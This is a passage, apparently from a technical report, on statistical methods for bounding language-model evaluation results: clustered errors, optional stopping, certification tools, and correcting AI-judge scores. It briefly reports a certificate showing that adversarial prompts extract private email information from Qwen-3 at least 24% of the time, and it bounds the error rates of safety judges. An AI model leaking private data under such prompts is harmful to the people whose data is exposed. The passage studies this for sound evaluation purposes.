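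Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which contains 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

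The design effect and the clustered standard error give approximations, because the tester estimates the correlation from the data. A company that wants a strict guarantee can treat each topic's average as one score between 0 and 1 and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 50 averages. This is valid because the topics are independent, but the margin is 19 points. Adding topics narrows the margin far more than adding questions per topic. If the same 1,000 questions were spread over 500 topics, two on each, the design effect would fall to 1.2.

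### Repeated answers to the same question

Because answers vary between runs, testers often ask each question several times. Suppose the company asks 200 questions five times each and counts 870 passes. The 1,000 answers shouldn't be treated as independent trials, because each question produced five of them.

Treating the 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate questions would be badly wrong for the steady model from the first section, which always passes the same questions. All five of its answers to a question get the same result, so the evidence is 174 passes out of 200, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval from 81.5% to 91.3%. The erratic model passes every question with probability 0.87 on each run, so its 1,000 answers are as informative as answers to 1,000 different questions.

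Miller's analysis covers everything in between. If $x$ is the model's probability of passing a question and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single answer to it, then $K$ answers to each of $n$ questions give an average with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Running each question more times reduces only the variance that comes from the model's randomness. The variance that comes from the choice of questions shrinks only as the number of questions, $n$, grows. If pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. Averaging each question's runs and then treating those averages as the sample gives a correct standard error, whichever kind of model is tested.

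Five paraphrases of one question also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument* estimates the uncertainty in its results by resampling whole questions, keeping the paraphrases of each together.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it picks less likely tokens. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true/false questions. On average, it answers two thirds of them correctly. At temperature zero it always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it answers three quarters correctly. The test then measures a different set-up from the one users will get, and the probability of a correct answer varies more between questions.

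### Small tests and the normal approximation

Miller recommends the textbook interval, which is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When answers are scored pass or fail, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of independent scores follows a bell curve more closely as the number of scores grows.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests are too small for the textbook interval. Expert-written questions are expensive. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts, cost an estimated $2 million, and other respected tests have only 15 or 75 problems. To check the interval, they drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained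 the true rate. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse.

The table compares four two-sided 95% intervals. Wilson's is a refinement of the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

| Passes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 of 1,000 | 84.9–89.1% | 84.8–88.9% | 84.8–89.0% | 82.7–91.3% |
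| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 75.1–99.9% | 64.6–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% | 69.6–100% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 1,000 questions, and both sides agree on this. Miller asks for "a large number of questions", and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands. With only 20 questions, the approximation can give absurd results, such as a pass rate above 100% or complete certainty after 20 passes.

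Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions too, and found that Miller's clustered standard error also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. In that case they favour a Bayesian analysis, which assumes a distribution for how much the groups differ, so its result is a model-based estimate in this report's terms.

They also advise against Clopper-Pearson, as too wide in practice. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants intervals to be right 95% of the time on average over many models. But a guarantee has to hold whatever this one model's pass rate is, and Wilson's interval doesn't. Suppose a model fails on 0.88% of questions and takes a test of 20. A single failure puts the lower end of Wilson's 95% interval for the failure rate at 0.888%, just above the true rate. At least one failure occurs in about 16% of such tests, so the interval is wrong about 16%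 of the time. Clopper-Pearson is wider because it keeps that error to at most 5% at every pass rate, and someone who has to sign a bound should accept the extra width.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All these formulas assume that the number of questions doesn't depend on the answers. Suppose the company wants to claim a failure rate below 5%, which requires 59 answers without a failure. Whenever a failure appears, the tester blames something about that batch and starts again with 59 new questions. If the true rate is 5%, each batch has a 4.8% chance of containing no failures, and the chance of at least one such batch in ten is 39%. The report on that batch would look the same as a report on an honest test, and only a record of the abandoned batches would show the difference.

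Recomputing an interval even a few times as answers come in raises the chance of error. A tester who computes a 95% interval after every 100 questions, up to 1,000, has about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true rate. If the tester keeps adding questions and recomputing without limit, some interval will eventually miss it.

If the looks are planned, the tester can divide the 5% among them. Ten looks at 0.5% each widen the final Hoeffding margin from 4.3 to 5.5 points. Anytime-valid methods go further and allow the tester to stop whenever they like, for any reason. A simple one for the 5% claim works like a bet:

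1. Start a running score at 1.
2. After each pass, multiply it by $0.98/0.95$, or about 1.03. After each failure, multiply it by $0.02/0.05$, or 0.4. These ratios compare how well a failure rate of 2% and one of 5% predict the result.
3. Claim a failure rate below 5% once the score reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 ($0.95\times0.98/0.95+0.05\times0.4$), and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. In either case, Ville's inequality implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, no matter how long the test runs. The tester may therefore check the score after every answer and continue after a bad stretch. The test is longer, requiring 97 passes if nothing fails, compared with 59 under the fixed plan, and about 30 more for each failure. But a failure no longer ends the attempt, so the tester has much less temptation to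 start again.

### Picking the best of many

Choosing the best of several results has a similar effect to choosing when to stop. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of its prompt, each on its own random sample of 1,000 questions, and every version has a true pass rate of 85%. The best score will typically be about 87%. Each version's one-sided lower bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high can reach 64%. If one is, the company is likely to pick that version.

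The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of candidates, 20, which gives each bound an error rate of 0.25%. All 20 bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, so the company can quote any of them. For a version that passed 870 of 1,000 questions, the correction lowers the bound from 85.1% to 83.8%. Alternatively, the company can use the existing results only to choose a version, then test it on 1,000 fresh questions and compute a bound that needs no correction.

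*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) bounds how often a lighter model, on the decisions it is confident enough to handle, disagrees with a full one. It computes a bound for each confidence threshold in a grid, with a Bonferroni correction over the grid. The reported certificate uses the same data to build the grid and to compute the bounds, so the exact guarantee applies only to a variant that uses separate data for each step, as the paper states.

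Two models being compared should answer the same questions. Suppose model A passes 870 and model B 850 of the same 1,000. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference is 2 points, give or take 3. But if A alone passed 40 questions and B alone passed 20, the other 940 don't distinguish them, and Miller's paired analysis gives a difference of 2 points, give or take 1.5. With 20 models, there are 190 pairs to compare. A Python library, *evalci* (2026), corrects for every pair the user could have reported, including those left out of the write-up. It offers two procedures. Benjamini and Hochberg's limits only the expected share of false claims among those made. Holm's limits the chance of even one false claim, which is necessary for a guarantee about every reported difference.

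### Certificates for reading comprehension

A company with a log of real questions can easily draw from it at random, but most testers have no such log. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) instead write a program that generates questions and so defines the distribution they are drawn from.

The questions come from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things and whose links are relations between them, such as a drug that treats a disease. To make one question, the program draws a random path through the graph and turns it into words with a randomly chosen template and random synonyms. It adds a text passage about each node on the path, so that the model can find the answer by reading. In the harder version, it also shuffles the passages and inserts distractors, which are passages about things that are linked by the same relation but lead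 away from the answer. The model picks from a list of options, so a program can grade the answer by matching text.

The team issued 50 certificates per model on Wikidata5m, a graph of general knowledge. Each covers questions that start from one chosen entity and follow a path of up to five nodes. They issued 9 more on PrimeKG, a medical graph, each for one question pattern such as "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?" Every certificate is a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval computed from answers to 250 questions. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds for four of the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier.

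| Model | General, plain | General, distractors | Medical, plain | Medical, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

Distractors lowered both ends of the average interval for every model. For the two largest models on general knowledge, the drop was much larger than the width of the intervals, which is good evidence that irrelevant text hurts performance. The evidence is weaker for the paper's conclusion that compressing a model's weights to 4 bits makes it worse, because the intervals for the compressed and original versions mostly overlap. On the medical questions with distractors, the compressed 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 did slightly better than the original.

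An average of 50 intervals also doesn't show how much performance varies between entities, which may be what a user most wants to know. Gemini's 64–75% could come from 50 similar entities, or from many easy ones and a few on which it nearly always fails. Each certificate separately holds with 95% confidence, so up to two or three of the 50 may be wrong. For all 50 to hold together with 95% confidence, each would need 99.9% confidence and an interval about 1.7 times as wide.

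The certificates cover only the questions the program generates. The team picked starting entities with very many paths, and people rarely ask chained questions with the answer options attached. A model can also get some of the questions right by guessing. The method improves on a fixed benchmark because the program makes new questions on demand, so memorised answers help much less, and because anyone can read what the percentage refers to. Chaudhary and colleagues published a later version in 2026 as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*.

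*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies the same method to AI agents that choose a software tool for a task. It reports one-sided upper bounds on the success rate from 1,000 trials. Each bound covers a single choice of tool, but an agent may have to make many such choices in a row to finish a job.

### A language for stating what is sampled

Writing such a program from scratch for every claim is laborious, and a small mistake can break the independence that the formulas need. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a programming language for writing them. The first line of a Lumos program sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the formula (Clopper-Pearson or Hoeffding). The remaining lines describe how to produce one random result, and Lumos runs them once for each sample. The tester therefore has to fix the sample size before seeing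 any answers, though Lumos doesn't prevent them from running the whole program again.

For the query-writing model, a program could treat the database as a graph, with tables as nodes and the links between tables as edges:

1. Draw a table at random, weighted by how often staff use it.
2. Draw a second table from those linked to it.
3. Fill both names into a randomly chosen question template.
4. Send the question to the model and run the query it writes.
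5. Record a 1 if the result matches the reference answer and a 0 otherwise.

An auditor who disagrees with the weights can change one line and run it again.

The team used Lumos to certify Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, as a driving assistant. In scenes with a right turn in the rain, the probability of a safe response was at most 10%. Another certificate gives a lower bound, with 95% confidence, of 24% on the probability that the text model Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information. Only the prompts are sampled for this certificate. For each one, BEAVER, the method from the first section that adds up exact answer probabilities, bounds the probability of a leak. The prompts come from an adversarial distribution designed to extract the information, so the 24% bound may not hold for ordinary users' prompts.

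In Lumos, the grader is a program or model outside the language, so any grading errors carry over into the certificate. Errors from external tools that rewrite prompts carry over too, because Lumos checks that a tool returns text but can't check that the text still contains the intended question.

Independence also depends partly on things outside the Lumos language. Lumos gives each run fresh random numbers, but external tools must not keep any memory between runs or change during the test. An AI grader that sees earlier answers in the same session breaks this condition, and so does a cache that returns a stored reply. The model under test must also stay the same, which is hard to verify when a company reaches it through a provider's website and the provider can update it at any time. The company can request a fixed version and ask the model the same few dozen control questions at the start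 and end of the test. A clear difference in the results would be a reason to discard the sample, but matching results wouldn't prove that the model hadn't changed.

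## Correcting for mistakes in grading open-ended answers

The bounds in the previous section start from a count of passes and assume that every pass is a correct answer. To check the query-writing model against an answer key, someone has to write a reference query for every question. For a summary or a piece of advice, there may be no key to write. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on using one language model to grade another, supports trying this by noting that human grading is expensive and that rule-based programs for grading open-ended answers are extremely hard to write.

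Suppose the company draws 1,000 new questions from its log and has no reference queries for them. An AI judge reads each question with the model's query and passes 870 of the queries. The Clopper-Pearson interval is again 84.8% to 89.0%. It is valid for the share of queries that this judge would pass, but not necessarily for the share that are correct.

### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

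Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. The judge's pass rate $q$ then has two parts, right answers that pass and wrong answers that pass:

$$q = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $q-f=p\,(t-f)$, so

$$p=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It needs a judge that passes right answers more often than wrong ones. With $q=0.87$ and $t=0.95$, the answer depends on how many wrong queries get through:

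- If $f=0.20$, the true pass rate is $0.67/0.75$, or 89.3%.
- If $f=0.40$, it is $0.47/0.55$, or 85.5%.

Grading more questions doesn't remove this error. If the judge still passed 87% of 100,000 questions, the interval would shrink to 86.8–87.2% and exclude both of these values. The raw score is right only when the two kinds of mistake cancel, which for $f=0.20$ occurs at a true pass rate of 80%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$ at 21 true pass rates. At all but a few of these rates, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate.

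Raw scores from a judge can lead to false findings even when the judge agrees well with human graders, though researchers often cite such agreement to defend them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numeric ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a judge has little random noise, even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant.

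### What 200 hand-checked answers reveal

The company doesn't know $t$ and $f$, so it has to estimate them. It draws another 200 questions from the same log, and both the judge and a human analyst grade the model's queries:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst finds the query right | 166 | 9 | 175 |
| Analyst finds the query wrong | 7 | 18 | 25 |

This gives $t=0.949$ and $f=0.28$, and a corrected pass rate of 88.2%. But the estimate of $f$ rests on only 25 wrong answers, and its 95% interval runs from 12% to 49%. Lee and colleagues carry the uncertainty through with this approximation, where $n$ is the number of machine-graded answers and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers among those checked by hand:

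$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

The 95% margin is 6.2 points. Uncertainty in $t$ alone would give a margin of 4.3 points, and uncertainty in $f$ alone would give 3.1. The uncertainty in $t$ contributes more, even though the company knows $t$ far more precisely, because an error in $t$ affects the seven in eight answers that are right.

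The formula above relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with 25 wrong answers. A company that needs a guaranteed bound can instead compute three exact one-sided limits, giving each a third of the 5% error rate: $q$ is at least 84.5%, $t$ at most 97.8% and $f$ at most 51%. Putting the least favourable values into the correction gives a lower bound of only 72%. The uncertainty in $f$ now matters most. If the company knew that $f$ was 28%, the same calculation would give 81%.

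The analyst's own grades give a better bound than either. With 175 passes out of 200 and no judge, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 83%. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge's corrected grades is better than using the hand-checked answers alone, assuming unlimited machine grades. If the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, it has to grade more than about 85% of each correctly. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did.

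### Prediction-powered inference

Another method makes better use of the same grades because it never estimates $t$ and $f$ separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. For the query-writing model it works like this:

1. The judge grades the 1,000 answers and passes 87.0%.
2. On the other 200 answers, the judge passes 86.5% and the analyst 87.5%.
3. The judge is therefore too strict by an estimated 1.0 point.
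4. Adding this to the judge's score on the 1,000 gives 88.0%.

The judge's bias cancels out, however large it is, because it has the same expected effect on both samples. Only random variation remains, in the 1,000 machine grades and in the differences between the judge's and the analyst's grades.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin | Strict 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's 200 grades alone | 87.5% | 4.6 points | 83% |
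| Correction with $t$ and $f$ | 88.2% | 6.2 points | 72% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 88.0% | 4.4 points | 79% |

The strict bound in the last row combines exact limits on the judge's overall pass rate, the share of right answers it fails and the share of wrong answers it passes.

The plain method gains almost nothing here over the analyst alone. A tuned version gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

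$$\hat p=\text{analyst's rate on the 200}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the 1,000}-\text{judge's rate on the 200})$$

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the judge is biased. The best weight here is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 87.8% with a margin of 3.7 points. Without the judge, the analyst would have needed to grade about 307 answers to get that margin.

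*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the older correction with $t$ and $f$. Lee and colleagues defend the older correction for use when the hand-checked answers are unrepresentative. Suppose the company reuses an old set of hand-checked answers, of which only 60% are right because someone chose hard questions. If $t$ and $f$ are the same as before, the older correction still gives about 88%. The plain prediction-powered estimate would be about 79%, because the judge greatly overstates the share of right answers in a set with so many wrong ones.

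That example violates the main assumption of prediction-powered inference, that the hand-checked answers and the machine-graded ones are random samples from the same population. The judge must also stay fixed and must not have been tuned on either sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, which excludes a leaderboard that picks the next pair of models based on the votes so far. The usual intervals also rely on a normal approximation. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend using it only with at least 50 human labels, and a resampling method with fewer. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15.

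### How many human labels a judge saves

Martinon and colleagues tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts have labeled safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge, labeled 65.5% of them risky, while the experts labeled 52.5% risky. In each of 1,000 trials, the team used a random 100 of the expert labels and hid the rest. Despite the judge's 13-point bias, the corrected intervals contained the experts' rate about as often as they should. With the tuned method, combining the 100 expert labels with the judge's labels gave as much precision as 143 expert labels alone. This rose to 157 when the team also split the conversations by field of application.

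*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between its grades and the human ones. On R-Judge the correlation was 0.59, so the rule predicts about 35% fewer human labels with unlimited machine grades. The query judge's correlation with the analyst is 0.65, which predicts 42% fewer. To halve the labels, a judge needs a correlation of 0.71. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

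Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no method of correcting it can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller than this limit. A judge that is much more accurate than the model can save more labels, but such a judge may not exist for the newest models. Human grading therefore remains a large part of the cost of bounding a frontier model's performance on open-ended tasks.

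### Judges that favour some answers

Arawjo notes that AI judges are known to tend to give higher grades to long or confident answers, to answers in a particular position, and to their own answers. The last bias is a particular problem for the database company if the judge and the query-writing model come from the same developer. Both may read "orders in March" as orders shipped in March, so the judge would pass the model's mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that relying heavily on a single judge skews benchmarks towards that judge's language and style.

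For a single model, such a bias is part of $t$ and $f$ and shows up in the hand-checked answers. Comparing two models is harder because the judge's error rates can differ between them. If the judge passes 87% of both models' queries, but its $f$ is 0.20 for one and 0.40 for the other, the true rates are 89.3% and 85.5%. A tester who measured the error rates on one model and applied them to both would report a tie.

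*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates can even reverse the sign of a measured difference between models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge's $t-f$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The correction divides by $t-f$, so a small value turns small errors into large ones. One comparison with shared error rates came out confidently negative when the true difference was positive. Fiedler advises testers to measure $t-f$ separately for each model before sharing error rates, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

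Corrections within a single study can also assume that error rates stay the same when the material varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items taken from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then corrected the results for 65,704 pairs and resampled both the reviewed papers and the error rates to get an interval. It acknowledges that this treats the error rates as constant across all those pairs.

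Better prompting can reduce some biases. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) describes showing a judge two answers in both orders to counter a preference based on position. It also describes having the judge write its own answer first and use it as a reference, to counter leniency. The reference can't help much with the shipping-date mistake, because it would contain the same mistake. Changing the prompt also changes the judge, so its error rates need to be measured again.

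### PAC-Bayes bounds on a judge's error rate

Instead of correcting a score, a tester can bound how often the judge is wrong. The simple way is to test the judge on labelled answers it was not trained on. The query judge disagreed with the analyst on 16 of 200 answers, so with 95% confidence its error rate is at most 12%. But those 200 labels cannot then be used to train a better judge.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use the same labels for both purposes. The danger is the one that arises in picking the best of 20 prompts: training selects, from a vast number of possible judges, one that happens to do well on this sample. The remedy is similar too. If a code of $k$ bits is enough to describe everything training changed, there are at most $2^k$ possible judges of that length, and the tester can divide the permitted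 error rate among them. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, this gives a simple bound on the true error rate $R$ from the error rate $\hat R$ on $n$ training examples:

$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Lamb and colleagues use a tighter relative of this formula, called a PAC-Bayes bound. Their main contribution is making $k$ very small. In their most compact scheme, 80 bits encode all the changes to Llama Guard 3, a safety judge with 8 billion parameters, and about 11 more bits record the length of the code. By the simple formula, 91 bits add 16 percentage points to the bound with 1,344 examples and 1 point with 300,567. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, needed at least 800,000 bits on the largest dataset and gave an uninformative bound of 100%.

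The team certified five safety judges on four datasets: Egida (792 examples), OpenAI Content Moderation (1,344), Aegis (28,984) and BeaverTails (300,567). At 95% confidence, the certificates bound the share of prompt-and-response pairs that the judge misclassifies as safe or unsafe. Separate certificates bound the Brier risk, the average squared gap between the judge's stated probability and the correct label of 0 or 1. On BeaverTails, the most compact judges had certified error rates between 17% and 23%. Getting a usable guarantee meant an error rate on test data 2 to 7 points higher than that of the LoRA versions.

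A certificate is void after any change to the model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the mix of users' prompts. Lamb and colleagues then require a new calculation on labelled data from the new source. The certificates suit someone who runs a safety filter on one fixed system. They are less useful for measuring the capability of the model being judged, because they don't separate the two kinds of mistake. The judge's pass rate can differ from the true pass rate by as much as the judge's error rate. If the query judge had a certificate of 17%, a score of 87% would therefore show only that the model is right at least 70% of the time, before allowing for sampling error.

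### When human experts disagree

All of these methods assume that the human grades are correct. If the true pass rate is 88%, but the analyst marks 5% of right queries wrong and 5% of wrong queries right, prediction-powered inference will converge to about 84%, no matter how many answers the analyst grades.

On many tasks, graders disagree even when none of them has made an identifiable mistake. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on decisions that executives face, concedes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Lee and colleagues assume that graders agree or that a fixed procedure settles disputes, and Lamb and colleagues assume that each answer has one correct label. Martinon and colleagues list disagreement among experts as an open problem for their software.

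The company could still get a bound by defining the capability as the share of queries whose answers a randomly chosen analyst from its team would pass, and drawing an analyst at random for each query. Disagreement among analysts then becomes part of the sampling, and the ordinary formulas apply, but the bound covers only that team.

A claim about qualified analysts in general needs many analysts, for the same reason that a claim about many topics needs many topics. If five analysts grade 40 queries each, and differences in strictness give grades by the same analyst a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.95 and the 200 grades carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. If one analyst grades everything, the data don't show how strict the others would be. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports averages of judges' scores also report how reliable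 the human ratings are.

### A narrow check or a broad judgement

A program that checks queries against references gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can inspect it. It covers only questions that have a reference, and it can pass a wrong query, such as one missing a filter, if the query happens to give the right result on today's data. An AI judge can consider whether the query answers the question, but it makes mistakes, and measuring how often requires human labels. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges between these two, which carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict. A judge that runs the query first will probably have a lower $f$, but the tester still has to measure $f$.

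A narrow check may cover the whole of a safety property such as "the query changes no data", in which case the company has no reason to accept a judge's error rate. For "the query answers the question", the company can divide the work between a program and the analyst. Suppose the program can grade answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions against reliable reference queries, and the analyst uses the 200 hand checks on a random sample of the other 300. If the pass rate is about 87% in both groups, the overall margin is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the tuned combination of judge and analyst. However, the company has to write the 700 reference queries, and any errors in them directly affect the result.

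## From a benchmark score to performance on similar questions

With a public benchmark, the company could skip most of the work described so far. The benchmark comes with questions, an answer key and other models' results, so a tester can compare a dozen models in an afternoon and anyone else can repeat the comparison. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

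Suppose the query-writing model passes 870 of 1,000 questions on a public benchmark. Those questions were not sampled from the company's log, so the score gives no bound on the model's pass rate for questions from the company's staff. It might still support the more modest claim that the model would pass about 87% of other questions like the ones on the benchmark.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

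*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that "87%" might refer to. *Benchmark accuracy* is the model's success rate on the benchmark's own questions, while *generalised accuracy* is its success rate on all potential questions similar to those.

The best estimate of both is 87%, but generalised accuracy usually needs a wider interval. Only the model's answers can change when the tester reruns the benchmark, whereas another 1,000 similar questions could also be easier or harder. The table gives approximate 95% margins after five runs of every question for the steady and erratic models from the first section and a third model in between. For the third model, differences between questions account for about a fifth of the variance in single answers.

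| Model with a score of 87% | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 points | 2.1 points |
| In between | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Erratic | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

*New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, explains that the textbook standard error of the question scores is valid for generalised accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

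The outcome of a comparison can depend on whether it covers only the questions on the test or similar questions in general. Suppose two models that get the same results on every run take a test of 100 questions. Both pass 79, model A alone passes another 8, and model B alone passes another 5. A is certainly better on these questions, by 87 to 84. For similar questions in general, the difference is 3 points, give or take 7, so B could easily be the better model. NIST notes that some pairs of models in its study may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

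### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend analysing benchmark results with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. A simple model of this kind gives each AI model an ability $\theta_i$ and each question an easiness $b_j$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i+b_j,\qquad b_j\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ passes question $j$ on one run. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, while the probability stays between 0 and 1. "Mixed" means the abilities are fixed numbers to estimate, while the statistical model treats the questions' easiness as random draws from a bell curve.

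Suppose the query-writing model has an ability of 2.6 and $\sigma$ is 1.5. It passes a question of typical difficulty 93% of the time, one that is a standard deviation harder 75% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation easier 98% of the time. Generalised accuracy is the average of $p_{ij}$ over the bell curve of question difficulty, which comes to 87%. This is below 93% because harder questions lower the pass rate more than easier ones raise it.

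The fitted model then splits the variation in the results by source. Differences between AI models appear in the $\theta_i$. For one AI model in this example, a single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.112, of which 0.023 comes from differences between questions and 0.089 from chance in the AI model's answers to the same question.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods they compared gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower with repeated runs of each question, and narrowest for the mixed model.

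A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one involving word problems about small tables of data and the other judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently across repeated runs than each argument, but their results varied more from one table problem to another. To narrow the interval for generalised accuracy, a tester therefore mainly needs more questions on the table task, while repeated runs help more on the argument task.

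The study also estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for the models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, and difficulty was only weakly related to the labels that the question writers had assigned. Balancing a test by such labels may therefore leave it badly unbalanced for AI models.

The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions, such as the bell curve. If the query-writing model passes nearly every question on one or two tables and fails nearly every question on four tables, its results form two clusters and a bell curve doesn't fit them. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check for this. But a check on 1,000 questions can miss a poor fit, so the result is still an estimate that depends on the statistical model. For a strict bound on generalised accuracy, the tester can average each question's runs and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume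 a bell curve.

The scope of a result also depends on what the analyst treats as random. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of AI research, fits a mixed model to several language models' yes-or-no answers to questions about 200 papers. It treats the papers as random draws but gives each question its own fixed effect, so the results can extend to similar papers but only for those questions. Four models showed no significant difference from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but a test can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't bound how large the difference could be.

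### When nobody drew the questions at random

Both the simple average and the mixed model treat the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions. Most benchmark builders don't sample at random, as discussed in the first section, so that population is usually an imaginary set of questions the builders might have written on another occasion.

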